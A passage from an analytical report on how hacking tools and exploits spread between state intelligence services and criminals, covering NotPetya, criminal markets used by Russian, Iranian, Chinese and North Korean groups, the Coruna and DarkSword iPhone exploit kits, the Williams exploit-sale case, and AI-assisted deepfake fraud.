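NotPetya followed on 27 June. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* attributes it to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit. NotPetya seems to have entered networks through the update service of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian finance program (Gofman, *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis*, 2017). It then stole passwords and used ordinary Windows administration tools to log in to other computers (Microsoft, *New ransomware, old techniques*, 2017). It also carried EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, EternalRomance, but Microsoft found that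 it tried these only after its other methods failed.

NotPetya cost just three of its victims a combined total of nearly $1 billion. One of them, the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley, lost its most important computer systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

### What criminals took from the leak

The operators of Adylkuzz used the exploit and the backdoor to install a cryptocurrency miner they already had. Proofpoint found a version of it from October 2014. The malware could not spread by itself, so the attackers scanned for vulnerable machines and broke into each one, according to SonicWall's *Attackers use EternalBlue exploit to enroll Adylkuzz mining botnet*. Once installed, Adylkuzz blocked the connection through which it had arrived, which kept out rivals and may have slowed WannaCry.

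Staying unnoticed suited the miner's operators, because a miner earns money only while it runs. A worm that shuts down hospitals brings police investigations and emergency patches, which could interrupt that income. Proofpoint traced about $43,000 to three of the operators' payment addresses and expected to find many more addresses.

A ransomware group might want to copy how fast WannaCry spread, but not how it collected ransoms. WannaCry could not automatically match a payment to a victim's decryption key, and the few victims who recovered their files had to contact the attackers and prove they had paid. Extortion works better when victims expect to get their files back. NotPetya's entry through a software supplier was also a poor model for most thieves, because it took preparation and hit every customer of that supplier, including many who would never have paid.

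The technique of stealing passwords from a computer's memory is easier to reuse because it doesn't depend on a particular unpatched flaw. Ransomware groups now routinely collect passwords on one machine to reach others, much as NotPetya did. That resemblance is weak evidence that they learned the method from NotPetya, because earlier versions of WannaCry were spreading with stolen passwords between February and April 2017, before NotPetya appeared.

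### Did the leak matter if a patch existed?

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed both the NSA's loss of the exploit and slow updating, noting that many computers still lacked a two-month-old patch. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), he compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military and asked governments to report flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had an interest in both arguments because it had written the flawed software.

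WannaCry's earlier versions help show how much the leaked EternalBlue exploit added. The FBI affidavit describes them as nearly identical to the May version except in how they spread. Without EternalBlue, they could move only through networks that the attackers had already entered, and they affected few victims. The May version used EternalBlue and reached much of the world. The attackers were the same and the ransomware was otherwise nearly unchanged, so the exploit must account for most of the difference.

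There is no known mass attack with EternalBlue in the 31 days between the patch and the leak, but Adylkuzz was spreading within 18 days after the leak. A capable group could have written an exploit in March from the patch alone, because comparing the old and new versions of a program often reveals the flaw. The leak, and later RiskSense's public version, apparently saved attackers work that few had been able or willing to do.

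The patch also mattered because it closed the route WannaCry used to spread between computers. Owners of supported systems had 59 days to install it before the attack, a short time for the many organisations that patch slowly. Owners of Windows XP had no patch at first because Microsoft no longer supported it. Even patched computers were at risk from NotPetya, which could use a password stolen from one machine to get into another.

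When the Hacking Team files leaked, Flash users had no patch, and criminals were exploiting the first flaw within a day. Attacks fell once Adobe fixed it. If the Shadow Brokers had released EternalBlue in January, when they published their list, Windows users would have had no patch either, and would also have faced a worm. If the NSA did warn Microsoft, the warning probably prevented much damage.

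An earlier warning might have prevented more harm. Buckeye was using one of the flaws almost a year before Microsoft fixed it in March 2017. If the NSA had reported that flaw when it found it, Microsoft could have fixed it before the attacks in Hong Kong and Belgium. But the NSA would have lost whatever intelligence the flaw was providing, which outsiders cannot measure.

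## States buy from criminal markets and steal for profit, 2014 to 2025

Criminals sell most of what hackers need for an ordinary intrusion, so state hackers do not have to wait for a rival service to lose its tools. Since 2014 Russian, Iranian and North Korean state hackers have all used tools or services from criminals. Some Iranian and North Korean hackers have also supplied criminals, and at least one hacker in China appears to have used an employer's spying tools for private extortion.

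### What a state can buy

Both buyers and sellers of network access advertise on criminal forums. In March 2024 a criminal linked to the INC ransomware asked for access to Dutch and French organisations and offered 2–5% extra for hospitals, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Other sellers offer passwords that they collect with infostealers. This malware copies saved logins, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from an infected computer.

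Many malware developers rent out their programs, so a customer can use one for a single campaign. Ransomware developers often work with affiliates, who break into a victim's network, run the developers' software and share the ransom. "Bulletproof" hosting firms ignore complaints about their customers.

Ransomware groups publish the files of victims who refuse to pay, so any intelligence service can read them for free. Google calls this an opportunity for states but gives no example of a service using such files.

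A state hacker can buy anonymously in this market without standing out, because criminals also hide who they are. According to SecurityWeek, US agencies found that one Iranian group worked closely with ransomware affiliates without telling them it was in Iran. A seller who doesn't know that a customer works for a government is not that government's proxy and, if arrested, could tell the police little about that government.

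### BlackEnergy and the Ukrainian power grid

BlackEnergy began as a program for denial-of-service attacks, and criminals sold later versions of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, used a modified version to disrupt Ukraine's power grid in late 2015.

Google does not explain how Sandworm got its copy. Sandworm could easily have bought one, or got it from another user. Either way, the criminal software accounts for only part of the attack. Sandworm still had to adapt a program made for flooding websites, get into the power companies and learn how their controls worked, and a forum seller could have helped with very little of that. Starting from a known criminal program also had an advantage, because anyone who found it before the blackout might have mistaken it for an ordinary infection.

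### Russia's disposable tools

Russian services bought more from criminals after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the change to limited resources and the demands of the war. It calls the approach "low-equity" because a service loses little when a defender discovers a rented tool.

Sandworm bought tools including DarkCrystal RAT and Warzone, which give an operator remote control of a computer, and the infostealer Rhadamanthys. It also rented servers from a Russian-speaking bulletproof host who advertises as "yalishanda". In one campaign, its hackers emailed a Ukrainian drone manufacturer and used SmokeLoader, a downloader popular with criminals, to install Rhadamanthys. Every program that Google names in that attack was also available to criminals, so the choice of a wartime drone maker as the target is better evidence of state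 involvement than any of the software.

Another Russian military intelligence group, Unit 29155, bought parts for its destructive WhisperGate operation of January 2022. The unit installed one of the operation's two wipers with programs sold on underground forums. That wiper also strongly resembled WhiteBlackCrypt, a criminal ransomware program. Ransomware is easy to turn into a wiper because permanently encrypting files has much the same effect as erasing them.

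Turla re-registered expired domains used by Andromeda, criminal malware that was widespread in the early 2010s, so it did not have to buy anything from the criminals behind it. It checked which infected machines still contacted the domains and installed its own spying tools on a select few. In September 2022 Google found old Andromeda infections across many kinds of victim, but saw suspected Turla software only in Ukraine. Defenders with hundreds of alerts to sort through may well leave a ten-year-old infection until last.

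Microsoft reported in December 2024 that a group that roughly matches Turla had used Amadey, another criminal botnet, to reach Ukrainian military targets. Google could not confirm this. If Microsoft was right, the Andromeda operation was part of a pattern of using criminal botnets.

Russia's SVR probably used criminals' work in the 2021 case of the European login token, which followed an infostealer infection. Google published an example of government passwords for sale on a forum, which makes it plausible that the SVR bought what it used. An infostealer's operator infects whoever happens to run it and may not know that one victim works for a ministry. A spy service can search the stolen data for such people and needs to buy only a few passwords.

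### Groups that work for a state and for themselves

While Sandworm used criminals' tools for state purposes, RomCom itself carried out operations for both profit and state purposes. It had been active since at least 2019, and its Ukrainian targets in 2022 included users of Delta, the army's battlefield management system. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that RomCom used zero-days in Microsoft Word in 2023 and in Firefox and Windows in 2024, which is unusual for a criminal group. A Russian service may have supplied them. But RomCom also had income from crime and could have bought them, so the zero-days are evidence of money and skill more than of government control.

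Conti was one of the largest ransomware groups, and its attacks on Costa Rica's government in April 2022 led the president to declare a national emergency. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its support for the Russian government. Somebody then leaked what appeared to be the group's internal chats. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, some members were interested in attacking particular targets and "may have been taking targeting directions from a third party". Chats like these are better evidence of outside direction than malware is, because they can include a request. But Google does not identify the third party, and the members could have been interested in political targets without anyone directing them.

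Former Conti members later appeared in a group that Ukraine's computer emergency team calls UAC-0098. The group had previously broken into networks for ransomware groups, but in early 2022 it began targeting Ukrainian government bodies and hotels, as well as European charities. Google thinks the work probably supported Russian aims. We can't tell from the change in targets alone whether the group acted out of patriotism, for pay or under pressure from the police.

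In China, APT41's state client is most likely the Ministry of State Security. Most of the group's thefts for its own profit have involved the video game industry, where it has also used ransomware. The US Secret Service attributed the theft of millions of dollars in COVID relief money to the group. Google calls this criminal work moonlighting, and notes that a government that allows it, openly or not, can keep skilled hackers available without paying their full cost. The arrangement resembles Evil Corp's in Russia, although APT41 seems to have done far more regular work for the state.

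i-Soon, another Chinese contractor, sold hacking to the government as a business. In February 2024 somebody published a large collection of its internal files, and in March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to the prosecutors, i-Soon charged state agencies about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. It allegedly broke into some systems on its own initiative and then looked for an agency to buy the data. In those cases the agency would have been a customer after the fact and would have had no part in choosing the victim. The allegations remain unproven.

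The Iranian group that hid its location from ransomware affiliates sold them access. For a percentage of the ransom, its members also helped the affiliates lock victims' networks and plan the extortion. CISA's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024), a joint advisory with the FBI and a Defense Department centre, describes this work and reports that the group was still attacking schools, banks, hospitals, defence companies and local governments in the United States in August 2024.

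The same people also stole data, probably for the Iranian government, but the agencies thought the government had probably not approved the ransomware work. If so, state-linked hackers were passing their access to criminals without the state's permission. Google could not confirm the group's work with the affiliates, but it found suspected ties between the group and "nanash", an online persona who used a criminal forum in mid-2020 to offer access to various networks.

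### North Korea

North Korea's government is the main beneficiary of the theft. Its hackers first targeted banks. One group, APT38, tried to steal more than $1.1 billion and, by Google's conservative estimate, stole over $100 million. Around 2017, as sanctions tightened, North Korea began to focus on cryptocurrency, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The team represents 11 governments, including those of the United States, South Korea and Japan.

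It estimates that North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, about 50% more than in 2023. Thefts brought in roughly a third of the country's foreign currency that year. The team counted only thefts it could attribute with high certainty, so the true total may be higher. But it valued the coins when they were stolen and ignored what the hackers lost in laundering them, so the government probably had less to spend than the figures suggest.

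The largest theft came on 21 February 2025, when hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a North Korean operation that the bureau calls TraderTraitor. The notice listed the addresses that had held the stolen coins but did not explain how the FBI knew who controlled them.

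According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the hackers, probably posing as recruiters, sent a job test containing malicious code to a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. From the developer's computer they reached Safe{Wallet}'s cloud systems and changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. The staff approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, which gave the hackers control of a wallet. Much of the team's account comes from an unnamed member government, so outsiders cannot check every step.

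The Bybit theft made up almost nine-tenths of the $1.65 billion that the team attributed to North Korea between January and September 2025. The US State Department later put the total for the year above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reached a similar figure and blamed North Korea for 60% of all cryptocurrency stolen from January to early December, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*. These totals depend heavily on a few successful thefts. Three hacks accounted for more than two-thirds of the money stolen worldwide, according to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025).

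North Korea carried out the Bybit theft itself but relied on outsiders to turn the stolen coins into cash. It usually sends stolen coins to private brokers, mostly in China, who keep a share and pay out the rest in ordinary currency. By September 2025 it had cashed out everything it stole from Bybit.

North Korean hackers also work with ransomware groups. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a September 2024 attack that used the Play ransomware. A North Korean group that most researchers call Andariel had entered the victim's network in May through a compromised account. In early September, an unidentified attacker entered through the same account, removed security software and prepared the network for Play. Andariel's remote-control tool kept communicating until the day before the ransomware ran, and its control server went offline the next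 day.

The timing makes it less likely that Andariel and Play bought the same stolen password independently. Unit 42 had moderate confidence that the two groups were collaborating, but could not tell whether Andariel had sold its access or joined Play as an affiliate. Play says it does not take affiliates, which would favour a sale, but a criminal group's description of its own business is weak evidence.

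The evidence is firmer for a second case. From February 2025 the North Korean group Moonstone Sleet leased ransomware from Qilin, a Russia-based criminal group, and used it on several victims, including a US healthcare provider. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team considers the hackers almost certainly Qilin affiliates, because that is how Qilin leases its software to outsiders. The team also reports that in 2024 North Korean hackers tried to sell stolen data to Stormous, another Russian-speaking ransomware group. The data came from victims that included NASA and the United Arab Emirates government. The team does not report a completed sale.

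Such deals seem small for a country that can steal $1.5 billion in a day. One reason may be that its hacking groups have to fund themselves. Andariel, mainly an espionage group, uses ransoms to cover expenses such as servers. TrendAI Research's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) suggests that separate North Korean cells share the same malware but each have to finance themselves. This is an inference from overlapping tools and infrastructure, but it would explain why an espionage unit seeks a ransom from one company while another unit steals from exchanges.

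### Ransomware for money and ransomware as cover

*ChamelGang & Friends*, by Milenkoski and Vögele, found that spy groups had used ransomware to collect ransoms, disrupt their victims, destroy evidence of their own activity, and make victims think that criminals had broken in.

ChamelGang is a suspected Chinese espionage group. Milenkoski and Vögele think it was behind attacks in late 2022 on the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, a major hospital and research institution, and on the office of Brazil's president. India and Brazil disclosed the attacks as ransomware incidents, and nobody had publicly named a culprit before this research. Ransomware can disguise spying because local police usually handle ransomware and intelligence agencies handle spying. If they don't exchange evidence, neither may see that a foreign service was involved.

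Google reports that UNC2286, the Chinese group that copied DarkSide's ransom note, also used real ransomware called SteamTrain. The copied note suggests a disguise, because a new extortion group has little reason to follow another group's wording so closely unless it hopes to frighten victims with a famous name. No public account reports whether UNC2286 tried to collect a ransom, which would be the most useful evidence of its motive.

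Symantec's *China-linked Espionage Tools Used in Ransomware Attacks* describes how a particular version of PlugX, a backdoor found only with China-linked spies, was used against government ministries in south-eastern Europe and South-East Asia between July 2024 and January 2025. In November 2024, the same version appeared at a software company in South Asia, along with RA World ransomware. The attacker demanded $2 million, or $1 million if the company paid within three days.

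Symantec rejected the idea that the ransomware was cover for espionage. It did little to hide the spying tools, the victim was not an obvious intelligence target, and the attacker seems to have spent time corresponding with the victim about payment. Symantec thought it most likely that one person was using an employer's tools to make money on the side. This is a sensible explanation, but it rests on ruling out alternatives. Chinese groups often share tools, so the extortionist could also have been someone outside the team that attacked the ministries. Symantec also wrote that Chinese spies had no history of stealing for money, which overlooks APT41's record of doing so.

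Iranian hackers have used extortion with no apparent interest in payment. In the Pay2Key campaign, they broke into Israeli companies, leaked their data and publicised the leaks. Criminals use leaks to put pressure on victims, but the FBI does not believe that Pay2Key was meant to collect ransoms, and the aim was probably to embarrass the companies. NotPetya was a cruder version of the same disguise, a wiper that displayed a ransom demand.

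### Cost, speed, deniability and private earnings

If security services bought from criminals mainly to save money, they would rent tools for routine work and keep developing their own for difficult targets, which is roughly what Russian groups do. According to TrendAI Research, Turla has used its own Kazuar malware since at least 2017 and later rebuilt it as a botnet that is hard to detect. Pawn Storm, another Russian espionage group, used a zero-day in Microsoft Office at the start of 2026. Cheap criminal software has not replaced such tools and probably makes them last longer, because a service that uses them less often is less likely to lose them.

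Speed is harder to separate from cost as a motive. Sandworm can put criminal tools to use at short notice, and it bought more of them after the invasion, when it needed tools quickly. But a service short of money would have done the same. The former Conti members are better evidence for speed, but only if a Russian service asked them to switch to Ukrainian targets in early 2022, which nobody has shown. They already had malware and knew how to work as a team, and no service could have trained replacements in a few weeks.

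Deniability clearly appeals to states, but its success is hard to measure because an operation that fooled everyone would still be classified as crime. Criminal intrusions far outnumber state ones, so states have plenty of crime to hide among. Several services can also use the same criminal product. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, a suspected Iranian group used Rhadamanthys in May 2024 in an operation with an Israeli nuclear theme, after Sandworm had used it in Ukraine and Poland.

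MuddyWater, an Iranian espionage group, was still buying this kind of cover in 2026. In data from an exposed server that MuddyWater very probably ran, TrendAI Research found the group's own Persian-language tools alongside ChainShell, a backdoor rented from a Russian-speaking criminal platform. ChainShell does not run on computers set to any of several languages of former Soviet countries, a common precaution among Russian-speaking criminals. An investigator who had found only ChainShell might well have suspected those criminals. The disguise failed because MuddyWater left a server open, so a more careful group could have kept its disguise.

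Private earnings explain the cases that the other reasons do not. Neither the Iranian group's ransomware work nor the RA World extortion gave a government any obvious saving or cover. Governments may tolerate such work as a kind of pay, as China's seems to do with APT41, but it can damage their own operations. The person behind the RA World extortion installed a non-public spying tool on the network of a company that had every reason to call in investigators. The extortion might have earned $2 million, but the tool gave Symantec the evidence to connect it with spying on several governments.

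## iPhone exploits pass from vendors to spies and thieves, 2021 to 2026

In August 2024 Google reported that hackers had put malicious code on Mongolian government websites to attack visitors' phones. The attacks ran from November 2023 to July 2024, and Google attributed them with moderate confidence to APT29, a group that works for Russia's SVR. The exploits were identical or very similar to those of the commercial surveillance vendors Intellexa and NSO Group, which sell the phone spyware Predator and Pegasus to governments.

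The vendors had used the exploits as zero-days. By the time APT29 used them, patches were available, so the attacks worked only on phones that people had not updated. APT29 delivered a program that steals login cookies. Google had seen the same program in a 2021 Russian campaign against European officials, so APT29 seems to have used an outsider's exploit to deliver a tool it already had. Its iPhone exploit triggered the flaw in exactly the same way as Intellexa's, so APT29 is unlikely to have developed it independently, but Google did not know how the group had obtained it.

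### The exploit market

A researcher who finds a flaw in the iPhone's software can report it to Apple, perhaps for a reward, or sell it to someone who wants to use it. Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them. Surveillance vendors combine exploits with spyware and the servers that deliver it, and sell the package to customers such as police forces and intelligence agencies. Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, develops its own exploits and sells them only to the US government and selected allies.

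Much of this trade is legal, depending on the country and the buyer. People call part of it a grey market because sellers often can't tell who will end up using their work. Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). In September 2023 it raised its offers for some phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million.

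Brokers usually pay in instalments. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), by the journalist Kim Zetter, describes contracts between the broker Operation Zero and a Trenchant executive, Peter Williams. Under each contract, Operation Zero would make a first payment after confirming that the code worked, and further payments if it kept working. In one case Williams also agreed to support the code for at least three months at $10,000 a month, because a software update can break an exploit even when the software's developer doesn't know about the flaw.

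Payment in instalments gives the seller a reason to keep an exploit secret while it works. Once a patch is out, the owner has much less to lose by selling the exploit again. This could explain how expensive exploits later reach buyers who could not have afforded them new.

### Coruna

In February 2025 Google captured parts of an iPhone attack by a customer of a surveillance vendor that Google did not name. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows the same exploit kit through two more groups. The complete kit contained 23 exploits in five chains, for iPhones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. When someone opened a malicious web page, the kit identified the phone's model and iOS version and sent the matching exploits.

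That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group that Google calls UNC6353 hid the kit in many Ukrainian websites, including those of equipment suppliers, local services and online shops. The group attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. Google worked with Ukraine's computer emergency team to clean up the sites.

By the end of the year, UNC6691, a criminal group operating from China, had put the kit on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The sites attacked visitors anywhere in the world. The phone security company iVerify, which found the kit independently, called this the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones, according to SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks*.

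The thieves used the kit so widely that it became easier to catch. On one site they had installed a debug version, which developers use to find errors. It left the exploits and their internal names readable. Google learned the name Coruna from this version and collected all five chains from the thieves' sites.

The evidence that all three groups used the same kit is strong. The software that chose and delivered the exploits was new to Google in February 2025 and disguised text and numbers in an unusual way. Google then found identical software on the Ukrainian sites, delivering the same exploits, and later on the Chinese sites. But Google had only parts of the kit from the first two groups, and only the browser exploits from Ukraine, so it could not check whether the vendor's customer or the suspected Russian group had all 23 exploits.

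The thieves probably added the final payload, the program that runs once the exploits have taken over the phone. It lacked the usual features of a surveillance vendor's spyware and looked for cryptocurrency instead. It searched notes for terms such as "backup phrase" and for the word sequences that can restore a wallet, and it could read QR codes in saved pictures. Other modules targeted 18 wallet apps.

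The payload's log messages were in Chinese, while the exploits came with detailed notes in fluent English. Some of the Chinese messages contained emojis, and their wording suggested to Google that a language model had written them. If so, AI helped with the easier part, since many criminals can write a program that searches a phone's notes for passwords, but very few could have written the exploits. No evidence suggests that AI helped the thieves get the exploits.

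Nobody has explained how the kit passed from one group to the next. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks its spread suggests an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. That is plausible, but nobody has found a payment, message or seller. One supplier could have served all three groups, so they may not have dealt with one another. They also may not have got the kit in the order in which Google noticed them.

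The debug version, with its readable exploits and their developers' names and notes, more likely came from someone who had the original files than from a recording of an attack. A group that recorded an attack on a phone, as Buckeye apparently did with the American exploits, would have captured only the disguised code that the server sent out. The files could have been sold, stolen or leaked from inside, and the debug version doesn't show which.

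### The Williams case

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the companies that became Trenchant. The US Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), accuses him of stealing seven trade secrets between April 2022 and June 2025 and passing on an eighth between June and August 2025. He intended all of them for a buyer in Russia. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

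Trenchant kept its code on a network not connected to the internet. Williams copied the files to a portable drive, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent them to Operation Zero under the name John Taylor. His first contract was for about $240,000 and a later one for $2 million. The contracts were worth about $4 million in total, of which he received about $1.3 million.

In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company put Williams, its new general manager, in charge of an inquiry, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Trenchant dismissed one of his subordinates, who denied taking anything. In June 2025 Williams sold another tool for $500,000. Days later he met FBI agents and described how an insider could have copied the code, using the same method he had used himself. He confessed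 in August, when agents showed him his contracts and payment records.

These records show the terms, date and price of the agreement between the two sides. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. Zero Day later reported that the court set his total restitution at $11.3 million.

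Less is known about what happened to the code after it reached Operation Zero. Williams told the FBI he had recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, yet he kept selling. On the day Williams was sentenced, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and said it had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). The Treasury did not name the user.

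Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Oleg Kucherov, one of the people sanctioned for helping Operation Zero's owner, is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal group responsible for ransomware attacks on US hospitals. His alleged role connects the broker to organised crime, but it does not show that Trickbot received any of Trenchant's tools.

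Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products rather than classified government ones, and that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the broker, Operation Zero, would resell them to the Russian government. Operation Zero advertised the Russian government as a customer, so Williams must at least have known that this was possible. Prosecutors have not shown publicly that a Russian service used any of the eight tools.

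### Did Trenchant write Coruna?

Some observers suspect that Coruna came from Trenchant and reached Russia through Williams. The developer Trenchant dismissed had worked on iPhone exploits there. Coruna's notes are in fluent English. iVerify's co-founder, Rocky Cole, said the exploit chain resembled frameworks from groups affiliated with the US government, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. A suspected Russian espionage group was using Coruna while a Russian broker was buying Trenchant's code.

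The Russian security company Kaspersky found a firmer connection, this one to an earlier spying campaign. In 2023 it had discovered Operation Triangulation, an attack on iPhones connected to its own office network. Kaspersky's *Coruna* compares the two sets of exploits for the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system, and shows that one of Coruna's five kernel exploits was an updated version of the one used in Triangulation. A shared flaw alone would have proved little, because the Triangulation flaws had been public for years and other researchers had written their own exploits for them.

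The updated exploit checked for iPhone software and Apple processors from late 2023, although Apple had fixed the flaw it attacked months earlier. It had no use for those checks, which were needed by newer exploits in the same kit. Kaspersky concluded that the developers had built all five exploits from shared source code, so the old one picked up the checks when it was rebuilt. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both.

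This rules out the possibility that a thief assembled Coruna from published research, and shows that somebody with the source code kept working on it after Kaspersky exposed Operation Triangulation. It does not identify that developer. Russia's FSB blamed the US National Security Agency for the campaign in 2023 but published no proof, and Kaspersky's analysis doesn't name a country or company.

The link to Trenchant remains circumstantial. Prosecutors have never disclosed which phones or programs Williams's eight tools attacked. A tool could contain several exploits, so the difference between eight tools and 23 exploits doesn't confirm or rule out a link. Many developers outside the United States write good English, and a resemblance to American frameworks could come from copying, as APT31 copied the Equation Group. Even if Trenchant wrote Coruna, a customer could have lost it. Prosecutors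 accused neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. A list of the stolen tools would probably show whether Coruna came from Trenchant, but the court sealed the company's and the intelligence agencies' statements about them.

### DarkSword

A second iPhone exploit chain, DarkSword, spread faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes several groups using it between November 2025 and March 2026. The first, UNC6748, attacked people in Saudi Arabia through a website that imitated Snapchat. Later in November, Google saw DarkSword in Turkey in activity linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, and in January 2026 another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna,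 was attacking Ukrainians with DarkSword by December 2025. The chain later appeared in the toolkit of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor that Anthropic disrupted.

DarkSword used six flaws to take over phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Attackers had exploited three of them before Apple had a patch. Coruna's known users had exploits for software that was more than a year old. So exploits can spread before they lose most of their value. DarkSword's developers, or someone with access to their work, supplied several customers within a few weeks while parts of the chain were still zero-days.

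Google believes that each group started from the same basic delivery code and adapted it. PARS Defense encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone. UNC6748's version contained a mistake that sent the wrong exploit to some phones. A Russian comment in UNC6353's code suggests that the group didn't know whether one of the steps was necessary. Like APT31's errors with the American exploit, the comment is a sign that the group was using a tool others had built.

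UNC6353's version of DarkSword also lacked support for iOS 18.7, which the other groups had been able to attack weeks earlier. The group may have received an older copy or paid for a more limited one. Unlike the other groups' payloads, UNC6353's was probably written by DarkSword's developers. It collected messages, passwords, location history and cryptocurrency wallet data, which could be useful to either a spy or a thief.

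As with Coruna, one supplier could have sold to all of these groups. UNC6353 obtained two unrelated iPhone kits within about six months, which suggests a regular supplier more than a lucky find. Operation Zero is an obvious candidate, but no published evidence connects it to either kit.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to limit the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. Governments, civil society groups and companies, including Google, take part. Under its voluntary founding declaration, states and vendors should act lawfully and accountably, use these tools precisely enough to avoid unintended harm, check the people they deal with, and understand their supply chains. A code of practice for states, also voluntary, followed in April 2025. It covers how governments should control their own use of such tools, choose vendors,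 license exports and respond to irresponsible vendors.

The declaration counts exploit brokers as part of the market, so it nominally covers second-hand sales, but its main tools apply at the first sale. A government can refuse to buy from a careless vendor, and a vendor can turn away a customer with a record of abuse. These checks would not stop an employee from taking an exploit on a portable drive, or a customer from passing on a copy years later. Neither text makes anyone responsible for tracing such copies.

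Russia and China do not support the process, so it has little influence over Operation Zero or thieves operating from China. It could do more about resellers elsewhere, such as the broker in South Korea found with Williams's code. South Korea is a US ally, and its authorities could investigate. Governments could also require vendors to tell Apple or Google as soon as they learn that an exploit has leaked. The vendor would lose a product and its government customers would lose a source of intelligence, so both would have reasons to resist.

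The US relied on criminal law and sanctions rather than the Pall Mall commitments in the cases of Williams and Operation Zero. Patches have been more useful against the exploits themselves. Google reported DarkSword's flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed them all by iOS 26.3. But old flaws can stay useful to attackers for a long time. Apple fixed one of the flaws in Coruna in December 2021, and CISA didn't add that flaw to its list of exploited flaws until March 2026, according to Help Net Security.

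## Cloned voices, fake faces and false job applicants, 2019 to 2026

Apple can patch an iPhone against a stolen exploit, but there is no equivalent fix for an accountant who obeys a voice that sounds like the boss. Criminals and spies impersonated people long before AI, and both now use AI for part of the work. Much of the evidence on states concerns North Korea, which has used AI to get its workers hired by foreign companies and to infect cryptocurrency holders' computers with malware.

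### What AI adds to deception

A language model can write fluent text in almost any language, so bad grammar no longer gives a foreign attacker away. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers who use models to sustain a believable conversation over many messages before they send anything malicious. APT42, a group working for the Iranian government, gave Google's Gemini model a target's biography and had it suggest a persona the target might respond to. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries at security and defence companies. Con artists have long done this kind of research, and the model mainly saves them time.

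Other software makes deepfakes, which copy a person's voice from recordings or replace one face with another in a video. Some of it works live, so a caller can appear with somebody else's face during a video call. Senior executives and politicians are easy to copy because hours of their speech are online.

AI also lets one fraudster deceive more people at a time, because software can run thousands of conversations day and night, more than a person could keep track of.

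### Which side moved first

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) is based on an account from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. Packet Storm's *Forget email* reports that the insurer believed the caller had used commercially available voice software, but a good human mimic could have made the same call.

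The evidence is better for a fraud against the engineering firm Arup in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong finance department received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He was suspicious until he joined a video call with people who looked like the officer and other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) put the loss at $25.6 million. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that everyone on the call except the victim was fake, and that the fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube.

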